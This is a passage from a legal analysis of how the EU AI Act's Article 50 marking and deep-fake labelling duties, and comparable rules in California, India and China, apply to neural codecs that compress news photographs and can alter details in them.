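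#### Foreseeable or accidental

A codec is meant to make a picture small enough to send, which matches the Commission's description of preparing content for distribution. Any digit it changes is an unintended error. A provider could argue that "assistive function" refers to a system's purpose, so compression still qualifies despite occasional errors.

The Act, however, does not make the marking duty depend on intent. These errors are also predictable, since engineers choose the bitrate and how strongly to reward realism, and researchers have published error rates. A rule that excused every unintended change would favour companies that never tested their codecs. The Commission has also stated that standard editing creates no new content, a description that fits a generative decoder poorly because it synthesises missing detail.

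Lack of intent is a poor argument that a picture's meaning did not change. It is a better argument under the editing exemption, which concerns the system's function. The Commission's Guidelines narrow that exemption by also considering the result, but a court could interpret the Act's exemption more broadly.

#### The whole picture or one detail

If a codec changes a police officer's helmet number from 48 to 46, a provider could reasonably deny that the change is "substantial". The photograph still shows the same officers in the same street, and the altered area may be a thousandth of the picture.

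The Act mentions semantics separately from the input data, which would be pointless if only the amount of change mattered. The Commission also includes changes in meaning among the factors to consider. Removing people from the Paris photograph clearly changed its meaning, because it was a news picture about the size of a crowd. The helmet number is harder to judge because it matters little in a general view of the protest but a great deal in a complaint against officer 48.

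The codec runs before anyone knows which of these uses the picture will have, so in a case-by-case assessment the provider would have to decide without the most important fact. The participants in Hofer and Böhme's user study, who saw little risk in a changed digit on a camera lens, also did not know how the picture would be used.

#### Where this leaves neural compression

Read literally, the Guidelines exempt most neurally compressed pictures but not the Paris photograph, and it is unclear whether they exempt the helmet picture. To tell which pictures are exempt, the provider would have to compare each one with its original on the sender's phone, so the phone is the most promising place to comply.

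Regulators would do better to exempt general-purpose codecs whose makers have tested them and keep the bitrate high enough that compression rarely changes an image's meaning. This approach stretches the wording of point 91, but it serves the Act's purpose of helping people recognise artificial content. Labelling every ordinary compressed photograph "artificially generated or manipulated" would make that harder.

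The mark would also be of little use to an editor or examiner. The European Commission does not require providers to record a picture's history, so the mark need not name the codec, the bitrate or the part of the picture that changed. An exempt provider can still record all of this.

### Who is responsible when a messenger compresses a picture

Suppose a newspaper reporter sends a photograph to the picture desk through a messaging app that compresses it with its own neural codec. The company behind the app is the provider, because it offers the codec as part of an app under its own name. It must mark the output unless an exemption applies. A company outside the EU has the same duty if it offers the app in the EU, and generally also if people in the EU use the output.

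It is less clear who the provider is if the messaging app relies on a codec built into the phone. The phone maker then supplies the system that produces the pixels, possibly on the recipient's phone rather than the sender's, so it is probably the provider, and the app's developer may only be using the codec. If the developer retrains the codec and offers the result under its own name, it becomes the provider of a new system. Article 50 imposes no duty for a free code library that is only a component and not itself an AI system, but it can for an app built with that library.

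The newspaper is probably not a deployer. A deployer has authority over an AI system, which the Commission describes as responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. The newspaper decided to send a picture through a messenger, but it did not decide to have a neural network rebuild the picture and may not know that this happened. One could argue that it is still a deployer, because the Commission does not require technical control and choosing the app was a decision about how to use everything in it. A court is unlikely to accept this argument, since it would make almost every business a deployer of software it does not know about.

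| Who | What they do | Likely role under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger company | Builds a neural codec into its app | Provider |
| Staff reporter | Sends a picture for work | None of her own, because any duty falls on her employer |
| Newspaper | Receives the compressed copy | Neither provider nor deployer |
| Newspaper | Chooses a neural codec for its own website | Deployer, and also provider if it developed the codec |
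| Bystander | Sends a picture privately | Outside the deployer's duties |
| Social network | Only passes the finished picture on | Neither provider nor deployer |

The alteration exemption refers to input data "provided by the deployer", but someone acting privately, such as a bystander, is not a deployer. Read strictly, the exemption would cover compression of a professional's photograph but not of a bystander's. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this gap, and a sensible court would read "deployer" as whoever supplies the picture.

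The social network has no duty under Article 50 to keep a mark that someone else added. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks. Very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks such as disinformation.

### When an altered news photograph becomes a deep fake

A deep fake under the Act is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has generated or manipulated. It must resemble something real, such as a person, place or event, and people must be likely to mistake it for authentic or truthful content. The deployer does not have to intend to deceive anyone. The Commission judges the content as a whole, including its message, its setting and what its likely audience expects.

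Under point 116, AI changes to insignificant aspects of a picture may not make it a deep fake. Examples include noise reduction, file compression and even removing a passer-by from the background. The effect in the particular case still matters. Removing a passer-by from a car advertisement is unlikely to mislead a buyer about the car, whereas a passer-by removed from a picture of a shooting could have been a witness.

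The Commission itself draws this distinction for news, saying that substantial AI editing of background details in journalistic images may affect how people judge their authenticity if it goes "beyond standard technical, editorial practices". An edit that is routine in advertising may be exceptional in a newsroom, and a published ethics code would be good evidence of what is standard there. The profession's own rules therefore have some indirect legal weight.

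Compression will normally be exempt under point 116. The Paris photograph might not be, because it resembles a real event, looks authentic and gives a false impression of how many people came. But Article 50(4) applies only to a deployer, so if the newspaper merely received the picture through a messaging app, probably nobody has to label it. The app's company could still have to add a machine-readable mark, and the newspaper would have to correct the picture under its own standards. A newspaper that chose the neural codec for its website would find it harder to deny that it was the deployer.

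The duty to label a deep fake image applies even after human review. The Act exempts AI-written text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, but this exemption does not cover images. News reports also do not qualify for the lighter disclosure that artistic and satirical works may use.

Viewers must get any required label by the time they first see the picture. The European Commission does not accept notices hidden under layers of menus. Meta puts its notice for AI-modified pictures in an options menu, which would therefore not be enough for a deep fake.

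### Police tools and the rules of evidence

Article 50 exempts AI systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes. The exemption covers both the provider's marks and the deployer's visible labels. The authorisation can come from EU or national law, which must state the purposes and circumstances of use and protect other people's rights. The law does not have to name a particular program. Other public authorities can also rely on the exemption if the law authorises them to use the system for these purposes.

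A police laboratory with such authority could enhance a frame from a robbery video without adding an AI mark. The exception would not apply if the police press office used the same program to improve a picture for a recruitment poster, because the Commission looks at each deployment separately. The poster might still be exempt as standard editing.

A defence expert has a weaker claim to the exception, which was written for detecting and prosecuting crimes, because an expert hired by the accused does neither under public authority. Prosecution and defence experts could therefore enhance the same frame with similar software, and only the defence version would carry a mark. A court should not infer from the missing mark that the prosecution's version is more faithful.

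The European Commission says in point 49 and an accompanying footnote that the law-enforcement exceptions concern only the duties in Article 50 and do not change the procedural rules on documenting, disclosing, admitting and assessing evidence. The exceptions therefore do not excuse a laboratory from keeping records. The police may omit the mark, but they must still tell the other side about the enhancement where criminal procedure requires it.

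A private garage whose surveillance camera uses a neural codec probably cannot use this exception, since it is not a public authority investigating crime. The camera maker would have to rely on the exemptions for routine processing. It could also cite the Commission's view that Article 50(2) does not cover mere recordings of the physical world, but that view applies only to recordings that AI has not manipulated. If the codec invents part of a number plate, the camera maker faces the same argument as the messenger company.

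### What the Code of Practice adds for edited images

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission announced a voluntary code that providers can follow if they have to mark pictures (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that do not sign it need to show compliance another way, and the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with those in the code.

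The Code calls for signatories to combine several kinds of marking for content their systems generate or manipulate, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The law firm PLMJ lists digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark that is hard to remove.

Whether a press photograph needs a mark depends first on Article 50(2), then on the Code. If an editor uses AI only to reduce noise and the meaning stays the same, Article 50(2) requires no mark. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) confirms that the Code creates no new legal obligations. If a designer uses generative fill to add people to a crowd, the exemptions no longer apply, and a provider that has signed the Code should give the picture both marks.

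The marks need not show that most of the photograph is genuine. They also should not identify its creator, because the European Commission says providers should not process information about the creator for marking purposes. The photographer's credit and a description of the edit have to go in the ordinary metadata, the caption or a fuller provenance record.

### California, India and China

Other governments have written labelling rules that would treat the same compressed photograph differently.

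California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to publicly available generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. The statute does not mention compression and has no general exemption for standard editing, so whether it applies to a codec depends largely on whether the codec counts as generative AI. The definition covers systems that produce synthetic content resembling their training data, which fits HiFiC's decoder well. A messenger company would argue that its users supply a real photograph and ask for the same photograph back, so the result is not AI-generated.

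AB 853, which California passed in 2025, postponed SB 942 to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. From January 2027, large platforms, including mass messaging services, must show users available provenance data and must not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. For some messengers, this rule could matter more than any label for compression, because it would discourage them from discarding a signed history when they compress a file. EU law only encourages platforms to keep the marks.

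Cameras, phones and other capture devices first produced for sale in California from January 2028 must by default embed a hidden disclosure giving the manufacturer, the device and the time, and must let users choose whether to include it. The disclosure need not describe processing inside the camera. If a phone's own codec changed a number in the image before saving the first file, the disclosure would correctly identify the phone but would not record the change.

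India comes closest to the European approach. Its amended information technology rules took effect in February 2026 and require labels and embedded identifiers for realistic synthetic audio and pictures. They exclude routine or good-faith editing, including noise reduction and compression, provided the processing does not materially alter or misrepresent the content's substance, context or meaning. This exclusion is in the binding rules, whereas the EU mentions compression only in guidance. The term "good-faith" also lets a codec maker argue about its intent, which the European text does not. But the condition about meaning still applies, so a changed helmet number raises almost the same dispute in India as in the EU.

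China's labelling measures have applied since September 2025. Service providers must put an implicit label in the metadata of AI-generated or synthesised content, and an explicit label on content that could mislead the public. The measures do not mention compression or exempt routine processing. They build on China's earlier rules for "deep synthesis", a term defined to include image enhancement and restoration as well as image generation. The output of an AI enhancer is therefore more likely to need a label in China than in the EU. A codec is less clearly covered because its purpose is to transmit a picture, but its maker has no exemption to rely on.

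| Law | Is compression named? | Treatment of routine processing |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Only in the Guidelines | Exempt unless it substantially alters the content or its meaning |
| California, SB 942 and AB 853 | No | No general exemption; depends on whether the result counts as AI-generated |
| India, 2026 rules | Yes | Excluded if it does not materially change the substance, context or meaning |
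| China, 2025 measures | No | No exemption; the related definition includes image enhancement |

A messaging service that operates in the EU, India, California and China could not settle its labelling duties by calling its process "compression". In the EU and India, it would need evidence of how often its codec changes what a picture means. In California and China, it would first have to argue that rebuilding a photograph is different from generating one.
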